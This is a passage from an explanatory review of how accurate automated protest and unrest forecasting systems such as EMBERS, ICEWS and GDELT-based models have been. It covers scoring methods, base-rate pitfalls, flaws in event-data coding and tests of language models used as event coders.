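# How accurate automated forecasts of protest and unrest from open online data have been

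## What these systems forecast and how a forecast is judged

Automated unrest forecasting uses computer models to estimate where and when protests, riots or political violence will occur. The models work from publicly available data, such as news reports, social media posts, web searches, exchange rates and food prices, which researchers call open-source indicators. The US government paid for much of the early work. Its defense research agency, DARPA, created the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007 to help policy analysts anticipate international crises. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, later ran a program called Open Source Indicators. That program supported EMBERS, a system led from Virginia Tech that has issued protest warnings for Latin America since November 2012. Research institutes and non-profit groups now also publish conflict forecasts.

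The accuracy of these forecasts depends a good deal on what counts as an event, what form the forecast takes and which score the developers chose.

### What counts as unrest

The EMBERS team had to define civil unrest before it could score its forecasts. *'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues) defines it as the many ways in which people protest against things that affect their lives and for which they hold a government responsible. Marches, strikes, occupations and riots all qualify. A strike against a private company usually does too, because it can disrupt daily life enough to draw the government in. Crime for private gain does not count, so gang members who stop public buses to extort money from the owners are not engaged in civil unrest, but people who then protest against the government's failure to control the gangs are. Illegal protests count, since an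 authoritarian government can outlaw every protest.

Unrest is almost everywhere under a definition this broad. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports hundreds of events every month across the ten Latin American countries that EMBERS covered. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Protest Tracker* lists only the most significant antigovernment protests, and in September 2026 it counted just over 107 worldwide for the previous twelve months. Predicting another protest in a big capital next week will often be right for the EMBERS list but would do badly on Carnegie's.

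### From public data to an analyst's desk

Most systems, such as EMBERS, work in similar stages. Software first collects the raw material (ingestion), then identifies each text's language, the city it concerns and the calendar date that a phrase like "tomorrow" refers to. Some systems, such as ICEWS, also turn each news report into event data, a database in which every row records who did what to whom, where and when. GDELT, a very large public database built from world news, does the same. Models then use patterns in the processed material to estimate what will happen. Finally, the system removes duplicates and weak candidates and issues the rest as warnings.

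Scoring a warning requires a record of what actually happened, which forecasters call ground truth. For EMBERS, analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, read newspapers and compiled a monthly list of protests called the Gold Standard Report. Intelligence analysts ultimately decide whether a warning deserves attention.

In one archived warning, dated December 27, 2013, the EMBERS system forecast with a probability of 0.87 that an ethnic group would protest over energy and resources in Quito, Ecuador, on January 4, 2014. A protest of that description took place in Quito on January 2, and the press reported it on January 5. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count lead time from the forecast to the news report, which gives nine days, although the warning came six days before the protest. Under their rule, a warning sent on January 3, the day after the protest, could still have matched the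 event with two days of lead time.

### Monthly risks, dated warnings and expected counts

The Quito warning is one of three quite different products that go by the name of forecast.

The oldest kind of forecast gives a country's risk of crisis over a month or a similar period. ICEWS made forecasts of this kind. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) did too, estimating each country's chance of losing its leader to a coup, a revolt or an assassination. The unit is the country-month, meaning one country during one month. Probabilities for such rare events are low even when the model is working well, so a user has to compare them with how often the event normally happens. Thailand was among the countries with the highest risk in the 2014 forecasts, at only 9%, and its army took power in May of that year. In *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014),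 a post on the team's blog, Predictive Heuristics, Beger defended the number as about 50 times the base rate of 0.17%. That comparison is too generous, because the 9% covers six months and the 0.17% covers one. The base rate over six months is about 1%, so the forecast was roughly nine times the normal risk, which is still a useful signal.

EMBERS issued dated warnings for individual cities, which are far more specific than country-month forecasts and harder to score. A list of country-months is fixed in advance, so scorers can count the quiet months that a model predicted correctly. City warnings have no equivalent list of non-events, so scorers have to match warnings with events and decide how close a match must be to count as a hit. EMBERS's basic rules required the predicted and actual events to be in the same country and within seven days of each other. An optional stricter rule also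 required them to be within 300 km of each other.

The last product is an expected count of events. ACLED, a non-profit organisation that records political violence worldwide, publishes these forecasts every week. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes the system, which predicts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province and country for each of the next six four-week periods. The model uses protests and riots as inputs but does not forecast them, so CAST's record provides little direct evidence about protest forecasting.

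An expected count can also hide what a user most wants to know, such as the chance of a rare but very deadly month. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. An average of 1.2 deaths can describe a place where one or two people are killed in a typical month, or a place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The contest therefore asked entrants to give probabilities for a range of possible outcomes.

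### The scores

Precision and recall apply to yes-or-no warnings. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by an event. If a system issues ten warnings and seven are followed by a protest, its precision is 70%. Recall is the share of events that the system warned of. If twenty protests took place and the system warned of seven, its recall is 35%.

Most models produce a probability, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which it becomes a warning. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* describes a model from one of the original ICEWS teams that forecast civil war onsets from 2000 to 2009. An onset is the start of conflict or unrest where there was none, so the outbreak of Syria's war is an onset and the war's fifth year is a continuation. With the cut-off at 0.5, the model caught two of the 40 onsets in the data and raised no false alarms. At 0.1, it caught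 15 but also forecast 245 onsets that never came. Lowering the cut-off, with no change to the model, reduced precision from 100% to under 6% and raised recall from 5% to about 38%, so a precision figure is close to meaningless without its recall.

The Brier score avoids the cut-off by grading the probability itself. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

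$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The Quito warning scores (0.87 − 1)² = 0.017. If no protest had followed, it would have scored 0.87² = 0.757. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The EMBERS papers report 1 minus the squared difference but still call it a Brier score, so in those papers higher is better.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen event a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) forecasts whether protesters will block Bolivia's main highways on a given day. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.677 for the following day, meaning it would rank a day with a roadblock above a day without one about 68% of the time. Because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, halving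 every probability would leave it unchanged.

### Why rare events spoil simple scores

If 20 of 2,000 country-months contain an onset of unrest, a system that catches 80% of the onsets and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other months would produce 16 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 198 | 214 |
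| No warning | 4 | 1,782 | 1,786 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Precision, the share of warnings followed by an event, is 16 out of 214, or 7.5%. Accuracy, the share of all months the system classified correctly, is (16 + 1,782) / 2,000 = 89.9%. A system that never issued a warning would have a higher accuracy, 99%.

False alarms far outnumber hits because there are 99 quiet months for every onset, so even a small error rate on quiet months produces many errors. To reach 50% precision while still catching 16 onsets, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 0.8%. If events were common, occurring in 800 of 2,000 months, the same 80% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate would give 640 hits and 120 false alarms, a precision of 84%.

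AUC does not reflect this difference. It is 0.85 in both cases if the system is treated as a plain yes-or-no forecaster. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues roughly that AUC gives as much weight to ranking the non-events well as to ranking the events well, which is suitable for voter turnout but makes forecasts of war look better than they are. It proposes plotting precision against recall at every cut-off and measuring the area under that curve. The chance level for average precision, a closely related measure, differs from that for AUC. It is roughly the share of cases that are events, which is about 0.005 in the conflict data of *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025). An average precision of 0.1 looks poor, but there it would be twenty times the chance level.

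Real systems behave much like the invented one. Over 25,748 country-months containing 44 irregular leadership changes, the model of Beger and colleagues caught 22 at one cut-off and raised 2,199 false alarms, a precision of 0.99%. Its AUC on monthly data was between 0.84 and 0.89. The table in their appendix implies an accuracy of 91.4% (the text beside it gives 98.8%, which does not fit the counts), against 99.8% for a forecaster who never warns. With a stricter cut-off, the model caught four changes and raised 77 false alarms. About half of those false alarms fell within six months of a real leadership change, so they were errors of timing, and how much that matters depends on what the warning is used for.

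Weather forecasters had the same problem in the 1880s. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 tornado forecasts in 1884 and claimed they were 95.6 to 98.6% accurate. Forecasting "no tornadoes" every time would have been 98.2% accurate.

The invented system could still be very useful to an analyst with too many countries to watch, because a month with a warning carries a 7.5% risk and a month without one about 0.2%. Its accuracy score doesn't show this. Every score needs to be compared with that of a simple forecast, usually from a base-rate model, which predicts that events will continue as often as they did in the recent past. If a city had six protests in the last three months, the forecast is two next month. EMBERS's builders compared their system with a model of this sort, and ACLED displays its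 forecasts next to a moving average of past violence.

The size of a reported improvement depends on the baseline. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti report that adding news text to a purely seasonal model cut its Brier score by 10.9%, from 0.247 to 0.220. But roadblocks occurred on roughly 38 to 41% of days, so forecasting that same percentage every day would have scored about 0.24, slightly better than the seasonal model. Compared with that constant forecast, the gain is about 7 to 9%. A simple baseline is even harder to beat in conflict data, because most observations record no violence. No deaths occur in 87% of the country-months that Hegre and colleagues work with, and in an earlier round of their contest most entries did worse on common measures than a model that always predicted no change.

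### Live forecasts and retrospective tests

A live forecast is recorded before the event. EMBERS e-mailed each warning to IARPA and MITRE as soon as it was generated, and the date of the e-mail became the forecast date, so the team could not revise a warning after the event was reported. In a retrospective test, researchers withhold part of the historical record from a model and have the model forecast it. The standard example is a model trained on data up to 2015 and scored on 2016.

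Most published results are retrospective, because such tests are quick and cover many events. These tests are vulnerable to data leakage, in which the model receives information that a real forecaster would not have had, inflating its score. An obvious example is training on later years and testing on earlier ones, but subtler forms are also common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, re-examined papers in leading political science journals that claimed machine learning predicts civil war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found leakage in every one of these papers. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used inputs that were proxies for civil war itself. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively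 better than logistic regression. The errors could be found only by examining the code and data, not by reading the papers.

In a careful retrospective test, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti forecast each of 1,762 days using models trained only on information available up to the day before, a procedure known as walk-forward testing. However, they chose the cut-off for precision and recall that scored best on the test days, which no live forecaster could do. This problem does not affect their Brier score and AUC, which need no cut-off.

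The main drawbacks of live tests are that they are slow and contain few events. Hegre and colleagues asked contest entrants for both live forecasts and forecasts of past years. For the live test, entrants submitted forecasts by June 2024 for the twelve months from July, using data that ended in April. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using data that ended the previous October. Hegre and colleagues wanted the extra years because one year of events provides little evidence and scores vary a lot over time. As of February 2025, a little over halfway through the live year, PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the contest, reported that Conflictology led at both country and local level. Conflictology is one of the simple benchmarks the organisers had supplied for entrants to beat.

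## Turning news reports into event records

Many unrest forecasts rely on event data that software has extracted from the news, so the software's mistakes carry over into the forecasts. If developers also check their forecasts against this data, a recorded protest that never happened can make a wrong forecast look right.

### From a sentence to a row

The traditional method works on one sentence at a time. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Science*: "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad." The software splits the sentence into subject, verb and object. It looks up Kerry in a dictionary of political actors, which lists him under the US government, then matches "complained about" to the action category "disapprove". The resulting row is "US government, disapprove, Russian government".

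The categories come from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), the coding scheme behind both GDELT and ICEWS. CAMEO has 20 broad event types, one of which is protest. In *Measurement of event data from text*, Brandt and Sianan (2025) put the number of finer codes at 295. Each type has a fixed score on the Goldstein scale, from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. An analyst can compare monthly averages of these scores to see whether relations between a government and its opponents are getting worse. The score depends only on the type of event, so a march of fifty people gets the same score as a march of fifty thousand.

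The software also has to assign a date and a place. The simplest choice of date is the day of publication, which is wrong whenever the article describes an older event. Places are harder to assign, and Brandt and Sianan mention the risk of confusing Paris, Illinois, with Paris, France. When GDELT cannot find a more precise location, it puts the event at the country's centre point. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to map kidnappings in Nigeria and found an unusually high rate in the Federal Capital Territory, which lies in the middle of the country. The site later admitted the finding was wrong.

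Verbs are hard to code because the same word can describe militants attacking soldiers and a prime minister attacking an opponent in a debate. ICEWS recorded articles about a war of words between the United States and Iran as 25 events in Washington in June 2019 in which the two countries fought with artillery and tanks. GDELT recorded a high-wind warning in the United States as an incident involving aerial weapons.

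The code also depends on whether the action has taken place. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike. Under PLOVER, a newer scheme that simplifies CAMEO, announcing the strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest and ending it is a concession. The distinction matters to forecasters because they can use announcements to predict protests. Software that confuses announcements with protests records protests that may never happen.

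### Two databases with different aims

GDELT is meant to catalogue every news report of an event. It covers events back to 1979 and publishes new data every 15 minutes. Its event count has grown roughly exponentially because it keeps adding sources. ICEWS used a steadier set of sources and was meant to be a chronology of what actually happened. Its event count stayed fairly stable even as it processed more stories.

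In 2013 Michael Ward and five colleagues compared GDELT and ICEWS on protests in Egypt and Turkey and on the fighting in Syria. According to Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, GDELT greatly overstated the number of events, while ICEWS missed some. Trained coders agreed with about 75% of the events that ICEWS identified. GDELT was especially good at locating events, despite its many false positives. Ward's group was not neutral, since it had worked on ICEWS, and it acknowledged that nobody had good ground truth for event data.

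Many GDELT records are also incomplete. In *Raining on the Parade* (2014), Weller and McCubbins found that only 39% of them identified both an actor and a target, and 14.4% of the records for 1979 identified neither. A target can be missing because the newspaper reported a march without saying whom it was against. Weller and McCubbins could not check the records against the articles, because GDELT's licences did not allow it to share the text. Three of GDELT's four creators had left the project in January 2014 amid a dispute over the rights to its sources.

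### The 2016 audit

Wang and colleagues tested both databases on protests. One of the four authors, Naren Ramakrishnan, also led EMBERS, and IARPA paid for part of the work.

They first checked whether databases with similar aims produce similar records, comparing GDELT and ICEWS with the Gold Standard Report, MITRE's hand-made list of Latin American protests, and with SPEED, a University of Illinois database that combines software with human coders. Even if one database always counts more protests than another, their counts should rise and fall together.

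| Comparison | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT and Gold Standard Report | Average correlation across Latin America | 0.222 |
| ICEWS and Gold Standard Report | Average correlation across Latin America | 0.229 |
| GDELT and ICEWS | Average correlation across Latin America | 0.317 |
| SPEED and GDELT | Both record a protest on the same day | 17.2% |
| SPEED and ICEWS | Both record a protest on the same day | 10.3% |

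A correlation of 1 means two counts move in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring 0.222 gives about 0.05, so GDELT's counts account for only about 5% of the variation in the hand-made list. Agreement was better for countries the Western press covers often, such as Brazil, and during large upticks, such as the jump in Venezuelan protests in early 2014, which both databases captured. Weekly or monthly totals matched better than daily ones.

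Wang and colleagues then tested whether the records described real protests. They used GDELT because it has linked to the articles behind most of its events since April 2013. Of its 431,549 protest records up to July 2, 2014, 344,481 had a valid link. Filtering the articles by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 records considered very likely to be about current protests. A machine-learning classifier found that only 49.5% of these referred to an actual protest, roughly in line with 1,000 hand-coded records. After all these steps, 21% of the valid links indicated a true protest.

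The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Taking 49.5% of 113,932 gives about 56,400 protests, which is 16% of the valid links. By either figure, about four in five links did not lead to a distinct, real protest.

ICEWS did better than GDELT. About 80% of its keyword-filtered events were protests, and fewer than 20% of its recorded events were duplicates. That 80% is more comparable to GDELT's 49.5% than to its 21%, which is a share of all valid links before any filtering. Even so, ICEWS's cleaner records barely improved its agreement with the Gold Standard Report. One likely reason is that ICEWS missed small local protests, which MITRE's analysts found by reading Latin American newspapers. ICEWS was designed for strategic interactions, often between states.

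Human-coded databases can give very different counts for the same country and year because research teams define their subject differently. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the other big researcher-led database, recorded 28. Uppsala's rules require an identifiable conflict between known groups that kills at least 25 people a year. ACLED also counts killings by unnamed gangs, which often work for the cartels. A model trained on one of these databases and scored on the other would score very poorly, even if it had learned its training data perfectly.

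### How the errors reach a forecast

Duplicates inflate the count most when an event gets heavy coverage. Suppose a town has two protests in March, each covered by one article, and two in April, one covered by a single article and the other by ten because a student dies. A database that does not remove duplicates would show 2 protests in March and 11 in April. A model that projects April's rate forward would forecast 11 protests for May, although two is a better estimate, and a model that detects acceleration would raise an alarm.

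Both databases removed some duplicates. ICEWS generally dropped a story only if another had the same publisher, headline and date, so a news agency report that appeared in twenty newspapers could become twenty events. GDELT merges reports with the same actors, action and place, but its check covers only the 15 minutes in which the event first appears. Duplicate reports of the mass kidnapping of schoolgirls in Chibok, Nigeria, created hundreds of extra kidnapping records in GDELT, which led FiveThirtyEight to conclude that kidnapping in the country was rising far faster than it really was.

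Software that reads a sentence without its context can record an old event as a new one. If protesters storm a parliament in June and their trial takes place in August, the August articles will describe the storming again. The database may then show unrest in a city that has been quiet for two months. A model trained on such data overestimates how long unrest lasts and forecasts it after it has ended. If the August records are also used to check the forecasts, these errors are scored as correct.

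Uneven press coverage is harder to correct, because a protest that no source reports never enters the data. When Weller and McCubbins examined GDELT, its sources were mainly American and British. A model trained on such data partly learns where reporters work, so it will tend to underrate the risk in poorly covered countries. This error may not show in the model's score if the ground truth comes from the same newspapers.

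Coverage also changes over time. If GDELT doubles its sources for a country, protest records might go from 200 to 400 a month while all records go from 10,000 to 20,000. Judging by the raw count, unrest would seem to have doubled. The protest share of records stays at 2%, so a forecaster might prefer shares to counts. But a national election fills the news with other political events, so the protest share can fall while the number of protests stays the same.

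Technical failures can also look like calm. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, found that GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph, a companion database of the themes, people and places in the news, is missing 1,665 consecutive 15-minute files from June 14 to July 2, 2025. Klimin recovered only about 14% of the estimated normal volume from web archives. If a model treats missing files as zeros, the gap would look like more than two weeks of worldwide quiet followed by a surge.

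### When rough counts are good enough

These flaws matter less for some forecasts than for others. In a comment on Weller and McCubbins's post, a member of Ward's research group argued that GDELT becomes less reliable as questions get more specific but is useful for global models of political conflict. Neither GDELT nor ICEWS was designed to remove every duplicate, and some users treat repeated reports as a sign that an event is important.

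There is a statistical reason why totals over longer periods work better. Suppose the true level of unrest stays constant for *k* days, and the errors on each day are independent of one another. Then adding up the days raises a daily correlation *r* to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With the audit's figure of 0.317 for GDELT and ICEWS, this gives about 0.76 for weekly totals and 0.93 for monthly ones. The real figures will be lower because the errors are not independent. A big story produces duplicate records for days, and coverage stays thin all year in a country with few reporters. GDELT and ICEWS also share some of these biases, which raises their agreement without making either more accurate.

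A monthly count of coverage can reasonably support a forecast that a country's crisis will get worse, the kind ICEWS made, but it is a poor basis for predicting a protest in a particular city on a particular day.

### What replaced ICEWS

The public ICEWS data cover 1996 to March 2023, and POLECAT replaced them from April, according to *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (Schrodt 2023). The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, sponsored POLECAT. Philip Schrodt also developed CAMEO and was one of GDELT's creators.

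POLECAT classifies events using PLOVER, which has 16 event types and records how an action took place separately from what it was about. POLECAT's software learns each category from 250 to 500 examples instead of relying on a dictionary of verbs. It reads passages of up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which gives it some context that single sentences lack. *POLECAT Documentation* lists over a thousand sources in seven languages and events from 2018 onward.

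The new method still had the old problems. Schrodt acknowledged that POLECAT produced too many false positives. Brandt and Sianan point out that it translates foreign articles into English before coding them, and translation loses the most information in languages with little training data. POLECAT also identifies actors by looking them up in Wikipedia, which may not yet have a page for a new protest movement.

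POLECAT did not last long either, and stopped receiving updates in 2024, according to *GENOME* (2026). Its authors, Dell'Orto and Kommandeur, work at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute that is building a successor, so they have an interest in showing that one is needed. Their data show POLECAT running until at least June 2024. Another HCSS tool uses POLECAT only up to the end of 2023 and the institute's own data after that, according to HCSS's *GINA Information Methodological Notes* (2026).

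Breaks like these create extra work for forecasters. Developers of a model trained on ICEWS need at least a few years of overlap between the old and new data to work out how counts in one series translate into the other. POLECAT's records from 2018 to early 2023 provide that overlap, but anyone who switched to POLECAT had to switch again within about a year.

HCSS's successor, GENOME, uses language models to extract events from newswire articles. It dates each event by when it happened, which should reduce the problem of old news. Its conflict events for February to June 2024 closely matched POLECAT's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because POLECAT had too many false positives and Dell'Orto and Kommandeur had no hand-checked records to compare with either dataset. GENOME draws on a single English-language news provider and takes only one main event from each article, so a round-up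 of strikes in five cities would normally produce one row.

GDELT, which is still running, coded events by matching text against dictionaries at the time of the 2016 audit. It is unclear whether it still does. The GDELT Project's *Scaling GDELT For A New Era* describes using Google's Gemini 3 model to redesign its search system, which is separate from event coding.

### Language models as event coders

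Language models are good at recognising a protest in a clear description. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, gave several models short accounts of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked them to choose one of ACLED's six event types. Small general-purpose models were right 62 to 79% of the time, while two models with extra training on ACLED's African data reached 94 to 97%. Protests were the easiest type for every model. But the accounts were ACLED's own summaries, which are much tidier than raw news.

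Small models can also be sensitive to details that should not matter. He and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on PLOVER's event types, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Giving the models detailed definitions and examples raised their average score from 0.457 to 0.633, while a specialised system that works through a decision tree scored 0.824. Reversing the order of the definitions changed 21.2% of the small models' answers. A routine change to the instructions could therefore shift a forecaster's event counts even if the level of unrest stayed the same.

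Filling in a complete event record is harder than choosing the event type. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on ACLED events from news articles in 20 languages. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 79.6 out of 100 for the event type but 58.3 for the complete record. A much smaller model trained on the data scored 78.4 for the complete record. The hardest part was identifying the groups involved, especially groups absent from the training data, for which no system scored above 30.4. This is a serious weakness for unrest forecasting, since new groups often matter most when a protest movement is just starting.

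Some of the high scores in this test come from easy cases. Nearly all the Korean and Japanese events were peaceful protests, so a program that always answered "peaceful protest" would score above 98 on event type in both languages.

Automated extraction of single facts can be accurate enough to use. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) reports that, in a check of 514 articles about violence in Colombia, the extracted location was correct 98.6% of the time and the number of victims 89.7% of the time. An error rate of about 10% in victim counts may be acceptable in a study of long-term trends but could mislead an analyst looking at one attack.

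Duplicate reports of the same event remain difficult to identify. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, took 500 documents from February 2022 that experts on the Global Terrorism Database had sorted into 371 events. The best method used GPT-4o mini to split up long news digests and then decide, pair by pair, whether two texts described the same event. It reproduced 203 of the 371 groups exactly, compared with 12 for the word-matching system the experts already used, but failed to match the other 168.

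Language models also tend to make up details that an article leaves out. When an article did not give a detail such as the number of casualties, most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested identified it as missing only about a quarter of the time. Thapa, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events* that a model may record a protest when the article only speculated about one. Dictionary systems make similar mistakes, but a language model's invented details can be harder to spot because they are plausible.

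Most of these tests used GPT-4o or smaller models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But Gu and colleagues did not find larger models significantly more accurate on their task, so better results may depend as much on clear coding rules and hand-checked examples as on model size. Their most practical finding was that experts who could see a model's suggestions accepted about 60% of them and finished their coding 25% faster.

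## Forecasting crises country by country

Event records contain many errors, but their monthly totals can still support forecasts about a whole country, and DARPA created ICEWS to make such forecasts. Its models earned some of the highest scores in the field, probably largely because both crisis and calm tend to persist within a country.

### Five kinds of crisis in 29 countries

The defense contractor Lockheed Martin coordinated several research teams for ICEWS. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes the models that the Duke University team built to forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis. Protest was not a separate category, and the closest to it was domestic crisis.

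Every month, the models estimated the probability of each kind of crisis in each of 29 countries up to three months ahead. These were the countries with more than 500,000 people in the area covered by the US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for Asia and the Pacific. They stretched from Madagascar to New Zealand and held about half of the world's population.

The inputs that changed from month to month were mainly event data, which software extracted from over 200 news sources. In informal checks by human graders, the software was right a little over 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for the best human coders. Other inputs changed slowly or hardly at all, such as political institutions, income per head, population and the number of ethnic groups excluded from power. Most of the models also used information about crises in neighbouring countries. To forecast June, a model used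 data from March, except for election dates.

The rebellion model combined slow-changing and fast-changing inputs. It set a starting level of risk according to whether a country had no excluded ethnic groups, one or two, or at least three. It then added the effect of hostile statements in the news, such as threats and demands, between the government and the opposition. Each additional hostile statement by the government raised the odds of rebellion by about 19% in a country with one or two excluded groups, but made almost no difference in a country with none.

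The starting levels mattered much more than any single month's news. Other things being equal, a country with one or two excluded groups began with odds of rebellion about 35 times as high as a country with none. The government would have to make about 21 hostile statements to raise the odds by the same factor. The number of excluded groups rarely changes from one month to the next, so it helps identify which countries are at risk but is little help in predicting when a rebellion will start.

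The insurgency model went further and gave each country its own starting level, so a country with a long insurgency in the training data began with a high forecast regardless of that month's news.

### What the high scores measured

Ward and colleagues estimated the models on data from 2001 to 2008 and tested them on later months, up to the end of 2010.

| Crisis | AUC on later data | Brier score on later data |
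|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Ethnic violence | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Domestic crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| International crisis | 0.98 | 0.03 |

These scores are excellent, but the team acknowledges that it also adjusted the models to do well on the later months, which can inflate the results. The bigger problem is that the models forecast whether a crisis would be present in a given month, so correctly forecasting that an insurgency would continue in its tenth year counted as a success, just as forecasting its first month did.

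Suppose, for example, that over a two-year test, five of the 29 countries have an insurgency in every month. A sixth has an outbreak in the thirteenth month that lasts until the end, and the other 23 have no insurgency. That makes 132 country-months with an insurgency and 564 without. A forecaster who predicted insurgency in those five countries every month, and nowhere else, would have an AUC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.02, despite missing the only outbreak.

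A "no change" forecast, which predicts that each country will be in the same state in three months as it is today, would do even better. A base-rate model instead projects the average of a longer recent period. In the example, the no-change forecast would give no warning of the new insurgency and would miss its first three months, but it would get everything else right, for an AUC of 0.99 and a Brier score of 0.004. A model has to beat this forecast to show that it adds anything to knowing today's situation, and Ward and colleagues did not report how theirs compared.

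Ward and colleagues ran one more test of the insurgency model, using data from January to March 2011 that arrived after they had finished it. The model gave its highest probabilities to the Philippines and India, both of which had long-running Maoist insurgencies. It also gave high probabilities to Bangladesh, Laos, Indonesia and Nepal. ICEWS recorded no insurgency in any of these four, so all would usually count as false alarms, but Ward and colleagues count only Nepal as a real one because the other three had some insurgent attacks. The model's only miss was Cambodia, where the data contained a single insurgent event in February, possibly a miscoded border clash with Thailand. The test included no clear case of a new insurgency, so it could not show whether the model would have predicted one.

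The Duke team also combined the five forecasts into the probability of at least one crisis of any kind:

$$P(\text{any crisis}) = 1-\prod_{k=1}^{5}(1-p_k)$$

If each crisis has a probability of 0.25, the formula gives a combined probability of 0.76. Ward and colleagues found that the combined forecast tended to be too high. One likely reason is that the formula treats the five crises as independent, when a country with an insurgency is also more likely to have ethnic violence. The forecast still missed the Solomon Islands in 2003, where ethnic violence occurred in five months.

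### The claims of 80% and 90% accuracy

ICEWS later expanded to most of the world. Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* describes rolling six-month forecasts of the five crises in 167 countries, drawn from over 80 models. The company claims more than 80% accuracy for the program's forecasts as a whole and more than 90% for iCAST, the part of the system that produces them.

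Lockheed Martin does not define accuracy or give the number of crises, so readers cannot check either figure. If accuracy means the share of cases classified correctly, a forecaster who never gave a warning would also reach 90% when crises occurred in 10% of cases.

Lockheed Martin's preferred example is Paraguay, where analysts forecast a possible domestic political crisis three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, describes the forecast. Mark Hoffman, a senior manager at Lockheed Martin, cited the case as an example of the wide coverage the company wanted from ICEWS. By then the system had 100 models for 177 countries and averaged several models for each type of event.

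The Paraguay forecast may well have been useful, but one success is weak evidence. Forecasting five types of crisis in 177 countries produces 885 forecasts per period, and some will be right by luck. Judging the Paraguay forecast would require knowing how many other countries had an equally high forecast but then no crisis.

### Civil war onsets and the Arab Spring

The Duke team also tested the civil war model, estimated for 1999, on onsets alone. It caught two of 40 onsets at a strict cut-off, and 15 at a looser one, with 245 false alarms. At the lowest cut-off mentioned in Predictive Heuristics, it caught only 24 of the 40. False alarms usually outnumbered correct forecasts by about ten to one.

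The team blamed its slow-changing inputs. Mountainous terrain, for example, helps explain why some countries have more civil wars than others, but it can't help predict when a war will start because it doesn't change. A second model added event data on protests and fighting, which change quickly. At a cut-off of 0.5, it correctly predicted 199 of 286 conflicts and raised 33 false alarms in the other 1,781 cases.

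Most of the 286 cases behind this apparently huge improvement were probably continuing conflicts. The team calls them onsets, but it also reports that only four civil wars began during the test period. It did not give any of the four an especially high probability. Senegal came closest, with about one in four in November 2011, a month before its war began. The forecasts for Nigeria, Libya and Syria were low, the highest being one in ten for Syria. Conflicts made up about 14% of all the cases, so a forecast of 10% would not have stood out as a warning.

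The team dates the Syrian forecast to September 2010, which it calls the month before the violence broke out. That date is probably a mistake, since Syria's uprising began in March 2011.

Criticism of ICEWS over the Arab Spring had begun well before this test. On February 11, 2011, the day Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak resigned, WIRED published *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (Shachtman, 2011). Shachtman wrote that US military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million on forecasting models in three years and that apparently none had predicted the upheaval in Egypt.

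The Duke team replied that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time. This is a fair defense, since none of the Arab Spring countries was among the 29, but it does not address Shachtman's criticism of the other models that the $125 million had paid for. The low forecasts for Libya and Syria suggest that ICEWS would have done no better with wider coverage. Its five categories were also a poor fit for Egypt, where the crisis began as mass protest. When AFCEA interviewed Hoffman about three years after the events in Paraguay, Lockheed Martin was still only researching forecasts of mass protests.

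### A simpler model and its later record

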